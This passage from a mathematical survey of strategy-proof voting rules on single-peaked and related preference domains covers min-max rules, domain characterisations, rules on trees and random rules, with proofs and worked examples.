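3. The ceiling that S imposes is the larger of this fixed ballot and the highest peak in S. We can rewrite it as the smaller of two numbers: the largest among h_S and the peaks in S, and the largest among ℓ_S, q and the peaks in S.

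The first of these numbers is the ceiling of S in a rule for n + 1 voters with β_S = h_S. The second is the ceiling of S together with the last voter, whose fixed ballot is ℓ_S. Every set of the n + 1 voters either contains the last voter or doesn't, so the lowest of all these ceilings is the min-max formula for n + 1 voters. ∎

Each new voter doubles the number of fixed ballots, because each old ballot becomes an interval with two ends. These intervals appear in the earlier rule for three voters and five alternatives if we treat voter 3 as the last one added.

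| Reports of voters 1 and 2 | Voter 3's option set | Fixed ballots at its two ends |
|---|---|---|
| 5 and 5 | 5 only | β_3 = 5, β_∅ = 5 |
| 1 and 5 | 3 only | β_13 = 3, β_1 = 3 |
| 5 and 1 | 4 to 5 | β_23 = 4, β_2 = 5 |
| 1 and 1 | 1 to 2 | β_N = 1, β_12 = 2 |

### When distance alone decides

Most proofs in this section choose a ranking that favours one side of its peak, which is impossible if voters always prefer the alternative closer to their peak. On a continuous line, each peak then allows only one preference, so every rule is trivially tops-only. But a strategy-proof rule is no longer necessarily a min-max rule, as Border and Jordan showed with a rule that jumps from −1 to +1.

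Suppose three housemates have a heater that can only produce 18 or 22 degrees. They report their favourite temperatures, and the rule chooses 18 if the median is at most 20 and 22 otherwise. If their peaks are 17, 19 and 23, the outcome is 18. If the middle housemate cares only about distance, she prefers 18, which is one degree from her favourite, to 22, which is three degrees away. If she would rather be too warm than too cold, she may prefer 22, and she can get it by reporting 21. The rule is strategy-proof for symmetric preferences but not for all single-peaked ones.

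The switch has to happen exactly halfway between the two outcomes. If the rule switched at 19 instead of 20, a middle housemate with a peak at 19.5 would get 22, which is 2.5 degrees too warm. She could report 19 and get 18, which is only 1.5 degrees too cold.

Massó and Moreno de Barreda prove that a rule for symmetric preferences is strategy-proof if and only if it can be built from a min-max rule and a set of non-overlapping intervals with no fixed ballot inside them. The set may be empty, in which case the rule is the min-max rule itself. When the min-max outcome falls inside one of the intervals, the rule selects the nearer end of that interval instead. If the outcome is exactly at the midpoint, the rule may select either end, provided that the choice depends only on which voters have peaks to the left of the midpoint, at it and to its right, and never switches from the right end to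 the left end when a voter's peak moves right.

Both conditions on midpoints are necessary. Suppose two voters use the rule that elects the higher peak, with a jump from 18 to 22, so that the midpoint is 20. Suppose the rule chooses 22 when the peaks are 17 and 20, but 18 when both are 20. The voter with peak 17 could then report 20 and get 18, which is closer to her peak. Now suppose instead that the rule chooses 18 when the peaks are 17 and 20, but 22 when they are 19 and 20, although 17 and 19 both lie to the left of the midpoint. The voter with peak 19 could then report 17 and get 18 instead of 22.

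Both domains allow strategy-proof rules that skip alternatives, but they require different ballots. If voters may hold any single-peaked ranking, the housemates must say which of 18 and 22 they prefer, because their favourite temperatures don't determine the answer. If preferences are symmetric, the favourite temperatures are enough. Symmetry is a strong assumption here, since a single housemate who minds the cold more than the heat violates it.

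## 1999 to 2026: which preference domains make the theorem true

After Moulin found the rules for a fixed preference domain, later authors started with the rules and looked for the domain. This may matter to a committee, which cannot be sure that all its members' rankings are single-peaked or that every single-peaked ranking is one a member might hold. From here on, voters may have different domains, but unless stated otherwise, each voter's domain contains, for every alternative, at least one ranking with that alternative as its peak.

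### How much one rule tolerates

Under the rule that elects the lowest peak, a truthful voter with peak p gets p if no other voter's peak is to the left of p. Otherwise the outcome is the lowest of the other peaks, some q < p, and she can change it only by reporting a peak to the left of q. Lying therefore helps her only if she prefers some alternative to the left of q to q. So the rule is strategy-proof if and only if every ranking in the domain gets steadily worse from its peak to the left end of the line. The order of the alternatives to the right of the peak doesn't matter. Of the 3,628,800 rankings of ten thermostat settings, 986,410 meet this condition, and only 512 of those are single-peaked.

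The median rule with three voters requires a much stricter condition, since it is strategy-proof only if all rankings are single-peaked. Suppose x < y < p, and a voter with peak p prefers x to y. If the other two voters have peaks x and y, the median is y, but she can get x by reporting x as her peak. The same argument applies when p < y < x.

Barberà, Massó and Neme (1999), in *Maximal Domains of Preferences Preserving Strategy-Proofness for Generalized Median Voter Schemes*, found the exact condition for every rule of this family, including rules for decisions with several dimensions. On a line, the condition depends on how much power each voter has. Voter i can *swing* the step from k to k + 1 if some set S without her has β_S > k and β_{S ∪ {i}} ≤ k.

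**Theorem (Barberà, Massó and Neme, 1999, for a line).** A unanimous min-max rule is strategy-proof if and only if every ranking in each voter's domain places y above z whenever y lies between her peak and z, y can be the outcome when she tells the truth, and she can swing every step between y and z.

To prove sufficiency, fix the other voters' reports. A voter who reports truthfully gets the point y of her option set that is closest to her peak. If z is any other point of the set, then y lies between her peak and z, and she can swing every step between y and z. So she prefers y to z.

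*Necessity.* Let z < y < p, where p is the peak of voter i. Choose a set S with which she can swing the step from z to z + 1. Put the voters in S at z and all others except i at y. If i tells the truth, the outcome is to the right of z, because β_S > z. It is not to the right of y, because y can be the outcome when she reports p, which means that the other voters together can hold the outcome at y. Call the outcome w. If she reports z instead, she gets z, so she must prefer w to z. If w is y, we are done. If not, we repeat the argument with w in place of z and find an outcome closer to y that she prefers to w. After finitely many repetitions we reach y. The case z > y is the mirror image. ∎

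In the rule for three voters and five alternatives with β_1 = 3 and β_23 = 4, voter 3 can change the outcome only between 1 and 2 or between 4 and 5. She must therefore prefer 2 to 1 unless her peak is 1, and 4 to 5 unless her peak is 5. Of the 120 possible rankings, 54 satisfy these conditions, while 16 are single-peaked. Voter 1 has more power and always gets her favourite when it is 3 or 4, so she may then rank the other alternatives in any order.

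Shigehiro Serizawa published an earlier condition in 1995 that was necessary but not sufficient. Barberà and colleagues show this with two voters and four alternatives on a line, where the rule chooses the median of the voters' peaks and a fixed 3. Suppose voter 2 ranks the alternatives 4, 1, 2, 3 from best to worst. Her ranking satisfies Serizawa's condition, which compares only 3 and 4. But if voter 1's peak is 1, the outcome is 3, and voter 2 can get 1, which she prefers, by reporting 1 as her peak. The new condition excludes her ranking because she ranks 1 above 3, a possible outcome between 1 and her peak.

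### Single-crossing domains

Voters whose preferences are not single-peaked can sometimes still be ordered consistently as a group. In a vote on an income tax, for example, if a moderately rich voter prefers the higher of two rates, so does every poorer voter, who gains more from redistribution. A domain is *single-crossing* if its rankings can be ordered so that, for any alternatives x < y, all the rankings that place x above y come before all those that place y above x. The rankings 123, 132, 312 and 321 (best alternative first) form such a domain in that order, although two of them put the middle alternative last and so are not single-peaked.

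Along the line-up, each pair of alternatives changes order at most once. There are m(m−1)/2 pairs, so a single-crossing domain has at most m(m−1)/2 + 1 rankings, which is 46 for the thermostat. (Achuthankutty and Roy leave out the + 1, although their own example with five alternatives has 11 rankings.)

Saporiti (2009), in *Strategy-proofness and single-crossing*, proved a version of Moulin's theorem for single-crossing domains to which no ranking can be added without violating single-crossing. In these domains, some alternatives may not be the peak of any ranking.

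**Theorem (Saporiti, 2009).** On such a domain, a rule is unanimous, anonymous and strategy-proof if and only if it elects the median of the n peaks and n − 1 fixed ballots, each the peak of some ranking in the domain.

The restriction on the fixed ballots is new. In the domain of four rankings above, no ranking has 2 as its peak. Suppose the rule takes the median of three voters' peaks and fixed ballots at 2 and 3, and the voters' rankings are 1, 2, 3; 1, 3, 2; and 3, 2, 1. The median of 1, 1, 2, 3 and 3 is 2, which is the second voter's last choice. If she reports 3, 2, 1 instead, the median becomes 3, which she prefers.

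If every fixed ballot is a possible peak, the outcome x is always the peak of some ranking Q in the domain. Consider a voter whose peak p lies to the right of x. She can only move the outcome left, to some y < x. She prefers p to x and Q has x above p, so her ranking comes after Q in the line-up. Since Q has x above y, so does every later ranking, including hers. She can't gain by lying. ∎

This proof does not use the shape of her ranking. If every alternative is a possible peak, the same argument applies to any y < x < p, so the whole domain must be single-peaked. Achuthankutty and Roy show that if, in addition, no ranking can be added to the domain, it satisfies the condition in their theorem.

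### Exactly the min-max rules

A domain is *top-connected* if, for every two neighbouring alternatives, some ranking in the domain puts the first on top and the second next, and another does the reverse.

**Theorem (Achuthankutty and Roy, 2018).** Suppose there are at least two voters and three alternatives. The unanimous, strategy-proof rules are exactly the unanimous min-max rules if and only if every voter's domain is single-peaked and top-connected.

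Top-connectedness requires two rankings for each of the m − 1 neighbouring pairs, so such a domain has at least 2m − 2 rankings. If any of these were missing, other rules would also be strategy-proof. The domain can contain only single-peaked rankings, because a voter with any other ranking could sometimes gain by lying. There are 2^(m-1) single-peaked rankings, so this is the upper limit. For three alternatives both limits are 4, and only the full single-peaked domain qualifies.

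The domain must be single-peaked for the rules that elect the lowest peak and the highest peak both to be strategy-proof. Suppose a voter has the ranking 4, 3, 1, 2 and all other voters have peak 2. The lowest-peak rule elects 2, but if she reports a peak at 1, it elects 1, which she prefers. In general, a ranking that is not single-peaked places some x above some y that lies between x and the peak. If all other voters have peak y, the voter with this ranking gains by reporting a peak at x, under the lowest-peak rule if x is to the left of y and under the highest-peak rule if x is to the right.

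*Why the domain must be top-connected.* Suppose voter 1's domain is single-peaked, but every ranking with peak x has x − 1 second. (If x + 1 is always second, use the mirror image.) Achuthankutty and Roy construct the following rule:

- If voter 1's peak is not x, elect her peak.
- If her peak is x, elect x if all the other voters prefer x to x − 1. Otherwise elect x − 1.

The rule is unanimous. The other voters matter only when voter 1's peak is x, and then they choose between two alternatives, so none of them gains by supporting the one she likes less. Voter 1 gets her favourite unless her peak is x and the rule picks x − 1. In that case she can't get x, because every report with peak x gives x − 1 and every other report gives the peak she reports. She gains nothing by misreporting, since x − 1 is her second choice.

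With two voters, three alternatives and x = 2, voter 1 may have the preference orders 1, 2, 3; 2, 1, 3; or 3, 2, 1, but not 2, 3, 1. The outcomes are as follows.

| | Voter 2's peak is 1 | Voter 2's peak is 2 | Voter 2's peak is 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 1's peak is 1 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| Voter 1's peak is 2 | 1 | 2 | 2 |
| Voter 1's peak is 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |

At the extreme profiles voter 1 always gets her peak, so the only min-max rule that could match this table is her dictatorship. But when her peak is 2 and voter 2's is 1, the outcome is 1, so the rule is not min-max. It is also tops-only, so Moulin's original theorem fails on this domain too. If voter 1 could have the preference 2, 3, 1, she would get her last choice when voter 2's peak is 1, and could do better by reporting 3.

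### A claim that needed correcting

In their 2017 working paper, Achuthankutty and Roy claimed, as a step toward this theorem, that every unanimous, strategy-proof rule is tops-only on any single-peaked domains, even if the domains differ from voter to voter. But their proof assigns one voter's ranking to others, which may be impossible unless all voters share a domain. In the 2018 published version, they keep the claim for a shared domain and report that it can fail when domains differ.

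Three voters and three alternatives are enough for a counterexample. Voter 1 may hold any single-peaked ranking. Voter 2 may hold any of them except 2, 1, 3, and voter 3 may hold any except 2, 3, 1. The table gives the outcome for each pair of reports by voters 2 and 3.

| | Voter 3 reports 1, 2, 3 | Voter 3 reports 2, 1, 3 | Voter 3 reports 3, 2, 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Voter 2 reports 1, 2, 3 | 1 | 1 | 1 or 3, whichever voter 1 prefers |
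| Voter 2 reports 2, 3, 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |
| Voter 2 reports 3, 2, 1 | 1 | 2 | 3 |

Voter 1 can do no better than vote honestly between 1 and 3. When voter 2's peak is 2 and voter 3's is 3, the outcome is 3. Voter 2 might want to lie, but the only other outcome she could reach is 1, which she likes even less. The same argument, with 1 and 3 swapped, applies to voter 3 when her peak is 2 and voter 2's is 1. In every other cell, nobody can reach an outcome she likes better. The rule is therefore unanimous and strategy-proof. But when voters 2 and 3 have peaks 1 and 3, the outcome depends on whether voter 1's ranking is 2, 1, 3 or 2, 3, 1, even though both rankings have the same peak.

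The published version adds half of top-connectedness as a condition. It is enough that, for all neighbours x and x + 1, every voter may rank x first and x + 1 second, or that, for all such neighbours, every voter may rank x + 1 first and x second. In the counterexample, voter 2 meets only the first requirement and voter 3 only the second, so neither requirement holds for every voter.

### Why no other rule survives on a top-connected domain

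The theorem about min-max rules remains true after the correction, because top-connected domains satisfy the added condition. We can also prove it without the tops-only claim. A min-max rule is strategy-proof on all single-peaked rankings, so it remains strategy-proof on a smaller domain, where voters have fewer lies to choose from. For the other direction, take a unanimous, strategy-proof rule on top-connected, single-peaked domains. Moulin's proof begins by showing that such a rule is uncompromising, using a ranking that places one whole side of its peak above the other. A small domain may not contain that ranking, so we need a different argument, which has three steps.

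1. *Groups can't gain either.* Suppose the truthful outcome is x, and a group can get y < x, which all its members prefer. For each member, the alternatives she prefers to x form an interval that ends at x − 1. These intervals have the same right end, so we can order them from shortest to longest. Start from the false profile and let the members return to the truth in this order. A member who returns to the truth can't end up with a worse outcome, so the outcome stays in her interval, and therefore in the longer intervals of those who follow. After the last return it is still to the left of x, which contradicts the truthful outcome being x. The case y > x is the mirror image. It follows that the rule is efficient, since voters who all preferred some alternative could all report it as their peak and get it.

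2. *A staircase.* Suppose the outcome is w, and x lies to its right. Let all voters with peaks at w or to its left switch to rankings with w + 1 first and w second. The outcome must then be w or w + 1, because otherwise these voters would go back and get w. No peak is now to the left of w + 1, so by efficiency the outcome is w + 1. Repeat this until the outcome is x. Everyone whose peak was to the left of x now has it at x.

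3. *The rule is uncompromising.* Suppose the truthful outcome is y, voter i's peak x is to the left of y, and by reporting a peak at y or to its left she changes the outcome to y′. As in Moulin's proof, y′ can't lie to the right of y or between x and y, so y′ < x. If she now reports a ranking with peak y′ instead, the outcome stays y′, because otherwise a voter who truly held that ranking would go back to the previous report. Climb the staircase from y′ to x. Compared with the truthful profile, the only voters who have changed their reports are i and those with peaks to the left of x. They all prefer x to y, so they could gain by making these reports together. This contradicts the first step.

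The mirror image covers peaks to the right of the outcome. The argument with extreme profiles from Moulin's theorem then applies unchanged, because each voter's domain contains a ranking with peak 1 and one with peak m. ∎

Achuthankutty and Roy build the same staircase, but at the end they compare two profiles with equal peaks, so they need the rule to be tops-only.

Their theorem also covers voters who care only about distance from their favorite alternative, provided that ties can be broken either way. On a thermostat with equal steps, a housemate who likes 20 degrees best is equally far from 19 and 21. Her domain is top-connected if she may rank either one second and the same holds for every other peak, but not if she always ranks the colder one higher.

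| Domain, for ten settings | Number of rankings | Are the unanimous, strategy-proof rules exactly the min-max rules? |
|---|---|---|
| Worse with each step to the left of the peak, any order to the right | 986,410 | No, voters can manipulate some min-max rules |
| All single-peaked rankings | 512 | Yes |
| Distance only, ties go either way | 62 | Yes |
| Largest single-crossing domain in which every setting is a peak | 46 | Yes |
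| Smallest top-connected domain | 18 | Yes |
| Distance only, ties always go to the colder setting | 10 | No, other rules are strategy-proof too |

### Domains that allow more than a dictator

The rule used to prove top-connectedness necessary is almost a dictatorship. It works on any domain where, for some alternative x, all rankings with peak x have the same second choice. Navin Aswal, Shurojit Chatterji and Arunava Sen introduced this *unique seconds property* in 2003. Chatterji and Zeng (2022), in *A Taxonomy of Non-dictatorial Unidimensional Domains*, study domains that contain two completely opposite rankings and satisfy some further richness conditions. They prove that such a domain allows a unanimous, strategy-proof and non-dictatorial rule if and only if it has the unique seconds property.

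Rules better than a near-dictatorship require more structure in voters' preferences. One of the weaker versions of single-peakedness has a threshold, a fixed alternative k. Each step from a voter's peak to k must make her worse off, and everything beyond k must be worse for her than k. The rest of her ranking is free. The matching rule puts all n − 1 fixed ballots at k, so it elects k if k lies between the lowest and highest peaks, and otherwise the peak nearest to k. On a line, the theorem on maximal domains yields exactly this restriction for that rule. With k = 1, the rule elects the lowest peak, and the domain is again the set of 986,410 rankings.

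Chatterji and Zeng show that, among the domains they study, exactly those with a single threshold have a rule that is anonymous, unanimous, tops-only and strategy-proof for every number of voters. The remaining non-dictatorial domains have two thresholds, and voters may rank the alternatives between them in almost any order. With two voters, every unanimous, tops-only and strategy-proof rule on such a domain lets one voter dictate between the thresholds.

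A complete list of strategy-proof rules is harder to give on the wider domains, because some of these rules depend on more than the voters' peaks. If every strategy-proof rule on a non-dictatorial domain of this type is tops-only and at least one is anonymous, the domain must be single-peaked.

### Two rules that test a domain

Bhattacharya and Pramanik (2026) show in *A simple characterization of single-peaked domains* that we can check whether a domain is single-peaked by examining only two min-max rules.

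**Theorem (Bhattacharya and Pramanik, 2026, for a line).** Suppose all voters share a domain in which every alternative is a possible peak. The domain is single-peaked if and only if the lowest-peak and highest-peak rules are both strategy-proof.

*Proof.* The lowest-peak rule is strategy-proof if and only if every ranking gets steadily worse from its peak to the left end. By symmetry, the highest-peak rule is strategy-proof if and only if every ranking gets steadily worse from its peak to the right end. A ranking is single-peaked if and only if it does both. ∎

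Neither the lowest-peak rule nor the highest-peak rule is enough alone to show that preferences must be single-peaked. A voter with the ranking 2, 1, 4, 3 can never gain by misreporting under the lowest-peak rule. Under the highest-peak rule, if everyone else reports 3, she can change the outcome from 3 to 4 by reporting 4. With an odd number of voters, at least three, the median rule is enough alone. If a voter with peak p prefers x to y although y lies between x and p, and half of the others report x and half report y, then the median is y when she reports p, and she can change it to x by reporting x.

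The two-rule test does not show whether a domain is top-connected. Removing rankings from a domain never makes a strategy-proof rule manipulable, so a domain can pass the test and still be too small for the min-max theorem to hold.

### From lines to trees

Bhattacharya and Pramanik prove their theorem for *trees*, which are networks with exactly one path between any two alternatives. A line is a tree with two ends. Four towns also form a tree if a central town c has a road to each of a, b and d, and there are no other roads. A ranking is single-peaked on a tree if the voter prefers each alternative to those that lie beyond it on any path from her peak. In the example, the single-peaked rankings are the 12 of the 24 in which c is first or second.

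The *extreme rules*, one for each end of the tree, generalise the rules that elect the lowest and highest peaks. For the end ℓ, we connect all the peaks by the paths between them and elect the point of this connected piece that is nearest to ℓ. If the peaks are a and b, the rule for d elects c.

**Theorem (Bhattacharya and Pramanik, 2026).** Suppose all voters share a domain in which every alternative is a possible peak. The domain is single-peaked on a given tree if and only if every extreme rule on that tree is strategy-proof.

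*Necessity.* Suppose a voter with peak t prefers a to b, although b lies on the path from a to t. Choose an end ℓ such that a lies on the path from ℓ to b, and give every other voter peak b. The peaks are then b and t, and the point nearest ℓ on the path between them is b. If she instead reports a as her peak, the nearest point becomes a, which she prefers.

*Sufficiency.* Fix the other reports, and let z be the outcome the rule for ℓ would give with those voters alone. If the voter's report branches off the path from ℓ to z at some point, including ℓ or z, or lies on the path, the rule elects that point. By telling the truth, she therefore gets the point q of the path that is closest to her peak. To reach any other point of the path from her peak, she would have to pass q, so she prefers q. ∎

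On a line, an extreme rule always elects some voter's peak, so it is efficient for any rankings. On other trees it can be inefficient. If two voters in the example rank the alternatives a, b, c, d and b, a, c, d, the rule for d elects c, although both voters prefer a. Neither ranking is single-peaked on the tree, and Bhattacharya and Pramanik note that extreme rules are always efficient when all rankings are single-peaked.

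In 2002, James Schummer and Rakesh Vohra described the full family of strategy-proof rules on trees, assuming that the domain contains all the single-peaked rankings and that the rule can elect every alternative. Their description assigns a median-type rule to each path and requires the rules on different paths to be consistent with each other. Unlike the extreme rules, it does not give the outcome by a single formula.

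## 2002 to 2021: rules that choose by lottery

Every rule so far picks one alternative with certainty. If two housemates want 18 and 25 degrees, an efficient and anonymous min-max rule uses a fixed ballot to settle the disagreement the same way every time, whereas a coin toss gives each of them an equal chance of getting their preferred temperature. A *random rule* assigns a lottery to every profile, meaning a probability for each alternative. Unless stated otherwise, voters may again hold any single-peaked ranking.

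Voters now compare lotteries, so strategy-proofness needs a new definition, and the usual one comes from a 1977 paper by Gibbard. A random rule is *strategy-proof* if, for every voter and every k, the chance that the outcome is one of her k favourite alternatives is at least as high when she tells the truth as when she reports any other ranking. Economists say that the truthful lottery *stochastically dominates* the others. Telling the truth then gives her the highest expected utility for any utilities that fit her ranking.

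Suppose a voter ranks three alternatives 3, 2, 1, from best to worst. If she votes truthfully, the rule picks 3 with a chance of 30%, 2 with 50% and 1 with 20%. If she lies, it picks 2 for certain. Voting truthfully gives her a better chance of getting her top alternative (k = 1), 30% against 0%, but a worse chance of getting one of her top two (k = 2), 80% against 100%. If she likes 2 almost as much as 3 and hates 1, she does better by lying, so the rule is not strategy-proof.

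Gibbard showed that if voters may rank three or more alternatives in any order, a unanimous random rule is strategy-proof if and only if it is a *random dictatorship*, which picks one voter with fixed probabilities and elects her top alternative. When the alternatives lie on a line and preferences are single-peaked, many other unanimous random rules are also strategy-proof.

### Fixed distributions instead of fixed ballots

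Ehlers, Peters and Storcken (2002), in *Strategy-proof probabilistic decision schemes for one-dimensional single-peaked preferences*, replaced each of Moulin's fixed ballots with a probability distribution. They took the whole real line as the set of alternatives, but Peters, Roy and Sadhukhan (2021) point out in *Unanimous and strategy-proof probabilistic rules for single-peaked preference profiles on graphs* that the 2002 theorem also holds for finite lines. As before, L(k) is the set of voters with peaks at k or to its left.

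**Theorem.** A random rule is unanimous and strategy-proof if and only if there is a probability distribution β_S for every set S of voters such that

- β_∅ puts all its probability on m, and β_N puts all of it on 1;
- for every k, adding voters to S never lowers the chance that β_S gives to the alternatives 1 to k;
- at every profile and for every k, the chance that the outcome is at most k equals the chance that β_L(k) gives to the alternatives 1 to k.

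The distribution β_S is the rule's lottery at the extreme profile of S. If every β_S puts all its probability on one alternative, the third condition is the cutoff test for a min-max rule.

*Necessity.* Take a unanimous, strategy-proof random rule.

1. *Swaps.* Suppose a voter swaps two alternatives that are next to each other in her ranking. For every k except one, her k favourites are the same set before and after the swap. Strategy-proofness applies in both directions, so the chance of getting one of those k is also the same. Only the chances of the two swapped alternatives can therefore change, and the one that rises in her ranking can't lose probability.

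2. *Only peaks matter.* This step follows Pycia and Ünver (2014), in *Decomposing Random Mechanisms*. Two single-peaked rankings with the same peak z differ only in how they interleave the alternatives to the left of z with those to its right. A voter can therefore get from one to the other by swaps of some x < z with some y > z. Suppose such a swap by voter i moves probability δ from x to y. Now let the other voters bring z to the top of their rankings, one swap at a time, without ever swapping x with y. Each of these swaps leaves the chance of x or the chance of y as it was, whichever of her two rankings voter i holds. Her swap moves probability only between x and y, so it still moves exactly δ. At the end every peak is z, the rule elects z for certain, and δ must be 0.

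3. *Crossing a cutoff.* Suppose a voter's peak moves from x to x + 1. By step 2, we may assume that she ranks x first and x + 1 second and then swaps them. By step 1, this can only move probability from x to x + 1. The chance that the outcome is at most k can therefore change only if x = k. It follows that this chance depends only on which voters have peaks at k or to its left. We can move those voters to 1 and all others to m without anybody crossing from k to k + 1 or back, and we arrive at the extreme profile of L(k). This gives the third condition. Moving a peak from m to 1 never lowers the chance of an outcome at or below k, which is the second condition, and the first is unanimity. ∎

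### Drawing a single number

A committee can create a random rule by drawing one of several min-max rules at random and applying it. Peters, Roy and colleagues (2014), in *Probabilistic strategy-proof rules over single-peaked domains*, and independently Pycia and Ünver, proved that every unanimous, strategy-proof random rule for single-peaked preferences can be created this way.

**Theorem.** Every unanimous, strategy-proof random rule is a mixture of unanimous min-max rules.

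*Proof.* Draw a number u uniformly between 0 and 1. For every set S, let β_S(u) be the leftmost k such that β_S gives the alternatives 1 to k a total probability of at least u. Use the alternatives β_S(u) as fixed ballots.

Adding voters to S never lowers the chances in this definition, so it never moves β_S(u) to the right. The ordering condition therefore holds for every u, and each draw gives a min-max rule. It is unanimous, because β_∅(u) is always m and β_N(u) is always 1. By the lemma on cutoffs, it elects an alternative at or below k if and only if the ballot of L(k) is at most k. This happens if u is no larger than the chance that β_L(k) gives to the alternatives 1 to k, so the probability of it happening is exactly that chance. The mixture and the random rule therefore have the same lottery at every profile. ∎

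This also proves the sufficiency half of the previous theorem, since the argument uses only the three conditions. Min-max rules are strategy-proof, so whichever one the committee draws, a voter who would get one of her k favourites by lying would also get one by voting truthfully.

Chatterji, Roy, Sadhukhan, Sen and Zeng give an example with two voters and four alternatives in *Probabilistic Fixed Ballot Rules and Hybrid Domains* (2022). Their notation runs from right to left. In the notation used here, β_1 gives the four alternatives chances of 40%, 30%, 20% and 10%, and β_2 gives them 50%, 20%, 10% and 20%. As u rises from 0 to 1, the fixed ballots change five times.

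| u | Probability | β_1(u) | β_2(u) | Outcome if the peaks are 2 and 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| up to 0.4 | 0.4 | 1 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.4 to 0.5 | 0.1 | 2 | 1 | 2 |
| 0.5 to 0.7 | 0.2 | 2 | 2 | 2 |
| 0.7 to 0.8 | 0.1 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| 0.8 to 0.9 | 0.1 | 3 | 4 | 3 |
| above 0.9 | 0.1 | 4 | 4 | 4 |

The first rule elects the lowest peak, and the last rule elects the highest. With peaks 2 and 4, the mixture elects 2 with probability 70%, 3 with 20% and 4 with 10%. The theorem of Ehlers and colleagues gives the same probabilities directly. For example, L(2) contains only voter 1, and β_1 assigns a total probability of 70% to alternatives 1 and 2.

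In general, the ballots can change only where u passes one of the cumulative chances of some β_S. The mixture therefore needs at most (2^n − 2)(m − 1) + 1 min-max rules, or seven in this example.

The published proofs are longer. Peters and colleagues use Farkas' lemma, a result about systems of linear inequalities, and a theorem about flows in networks. Pycia and Ünver build the mixture step by step. For each S, they take the rightmost alternative to which β_S gives a positive chance. They use these alternatives as the fixed ballots of the first rule and give that rule the largest weight that fits. They then subtract the weighted rule and repeat with what remains. In the example, this produces the six rules in the table, from bottom to top.

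Pycia and Ünver emphasise a practical use of the result. A committee can draw the min-max rule and announce it before anybody votes. The members then face a deterministic rule and have no reason to lie, even though they know which rule was drawn.

### The same lottery from different mixtures

Suppose two voters have fixed distributions β_1 and β_2 that each put probability one half on 1 and one half on m. If the peaks are p < q, the probability of an outcome at or below k is 0 for k < p, one half for p ≤ k < q, and 1 for k ≥ q. The rule therefore elects each peak with probability one half.

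If u is at most one half, both ballots are 1 and the rule elects the lowest peak. If u is larger, both ballots are m and the rule elects the highest peak. The argument with u thus produces a coin toss between the lowest and the highest peak. The committee could instead toss a coin between the two voters and elect the winner's peak. This second procedure mixes the rule with β_1 = 1 and β_2 = m, which makes voter 1 a dictator, and the rule with the two ballots exchanged. Both procedures give the same lottery at every profile, so the mixture is not unique.

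The chance of an outcome at or below k depends only on how often the ballot of the single set L(k) is at most k, not on how that ballot varies with the ballots of other sets. So any way of drawing all the ballots at once gives the same random rule, provided that each β_S has the right distribution and the ordering condition holds in every draw. With a single u, all the ballots move right together.

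The choice of mixture matters if the committee announces the draw, because the lowest-peak and highest-peak rules treat the voters alike and a dictatorship does not. Pycia and Ünver prove that an anonymous random rule is always a mixture of anonymous min-max rules. This follows from the argument with u, because if β_S depends only on the size of S, so does β_S(u). For instance, electing the peak of a randomly chosen voter gives the same lottery as electing the k-th lowest peak for a randomly chosen k. If the peaks are numbers, the expected outcome of this rule is their average, which no deterministic strategy-proof rule can elect at every profile.

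### When a random rule is not a mixture

The theorem needs an assumption beyond strategy-proofness. Pycia and Ünver show that a strategy-proof random rule on a line is a mixture of strategy-proof, tops-only deterministic rules if it is tops-only, even if it isn't unanimous. But on the domain of all rankings, they found a counterexample with one voter and three alternatives. The rule picks each of her two favourites with probability one half. It is strategy-proof because telling the truth gives her top choice with probability one half and one of her top two with certainty, and no lie can raise either probability.

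If the rule were a mixture of deterministic rules, each of them would give the voter her favourite from some fixed option set. No option set could contain just one alternative, because she might rank that alternative last, and the rule never elects her last choice. The rule elects her second choice with probability one half. When she ranks 1 first, this happens only if the option set is {2, 3}, so that set must have probability one half. By the same argument, {1, 3} and {1, 2} must each have probability one half. The three probabilities add up to more than 1, so the rule is not a mixture.

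On a line of three alternatives, the same rule is a mixture. It elects 2 half the time and otherwise lets the voter choose between 1 and 3. The counterexample depends on rankings that put 2 last, which do not occur on a line.

Peters, Roy and Sadhukhan show that on trees, too, some unanimous, strategy-proof random rules are not mixtures of unanimous, strategy-proof deterministic rules. Every unanimous, strategy-proof random rule on a tree is still determined by its lotteries at the profiles in which every peak is an end of the tree. With three outer towns around a central one, there are 3^n such profiles, compared with 2^n extreme profiles on a line.

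Chatterji and colleagues found the same failure on a line when voters may rank some of the middle alternatives in any order. They imagine a city centre with a dense transport network and a railway line to a suburb on each side. Residents vote on where to build a public facility. Those in the centre may rank the central locations in any order. Those in a suburb prefer locations nearer to them along their own line, and their favourite central location is the one where their line arrives. Within a suburb they don't live in, everybody prefers stations closer to the centre. The two stations where the lines meet the centre are called thresholds, and rankings of this kind are called *hybrid*.

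Their example with two voters is no longer strategy-proof if the thresholds are 2 and 4. Suppose voter 1 has peak 2 and voter 2 ranks the alternatives 4, 2, 3, 1. The truth gives voter 2 one of her two favourites with a chance of 80%, and by reporting a peak at 2 she gets 2 for certain. (Chatterji and colleagues say that the lie stochastically dominates the truth, which isn't quite right, since the truth leaves her a 10% chance of getting 4. A violation only requires that the truth does not dominate the lie.)

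On the hybrid domain, a unanimous random rule is strategy-proof if and only if it has fixed distributions β_S as before and they fit a set of voter weights that add up to 1. Each β_S must put the total weight of S at or to the left of the left threshold and the rest at or to the right of the right threshold, which leaves no probability strictly between them. If all peaks lie at or between the thresholds, the rule is a random dictatorship. A deterministic rule must give one voter a weight of 1, so she dictates between the thresholds.

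With three voters, five alternatives and thresholds 2 and 4, Chatterji and colleagues give each voter a weight of one third and use these distributions:

| Voters in S | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 1 |
| One | 1/3 | 0 | 0 | 1/3 | 1/3 |
| Two | 1/3 | 1/3 | 0 | 0 | 1/3 |
| All three | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Suppose this rule were a mixture of unanimous, strategy-proof deterministic rules. Each of them would have a dictator in the middle, and each voter would be that dictator with probability one third. When voter 1 dictates, her ballot β_1 must be 1 or 2. It is never 2, so it is 1, and by the ordering condition β_12 is also 1. The same holds when voter 2 dictates. So β_12 would be 1 with probability at least two thirds, but its probability in the table is only one third.

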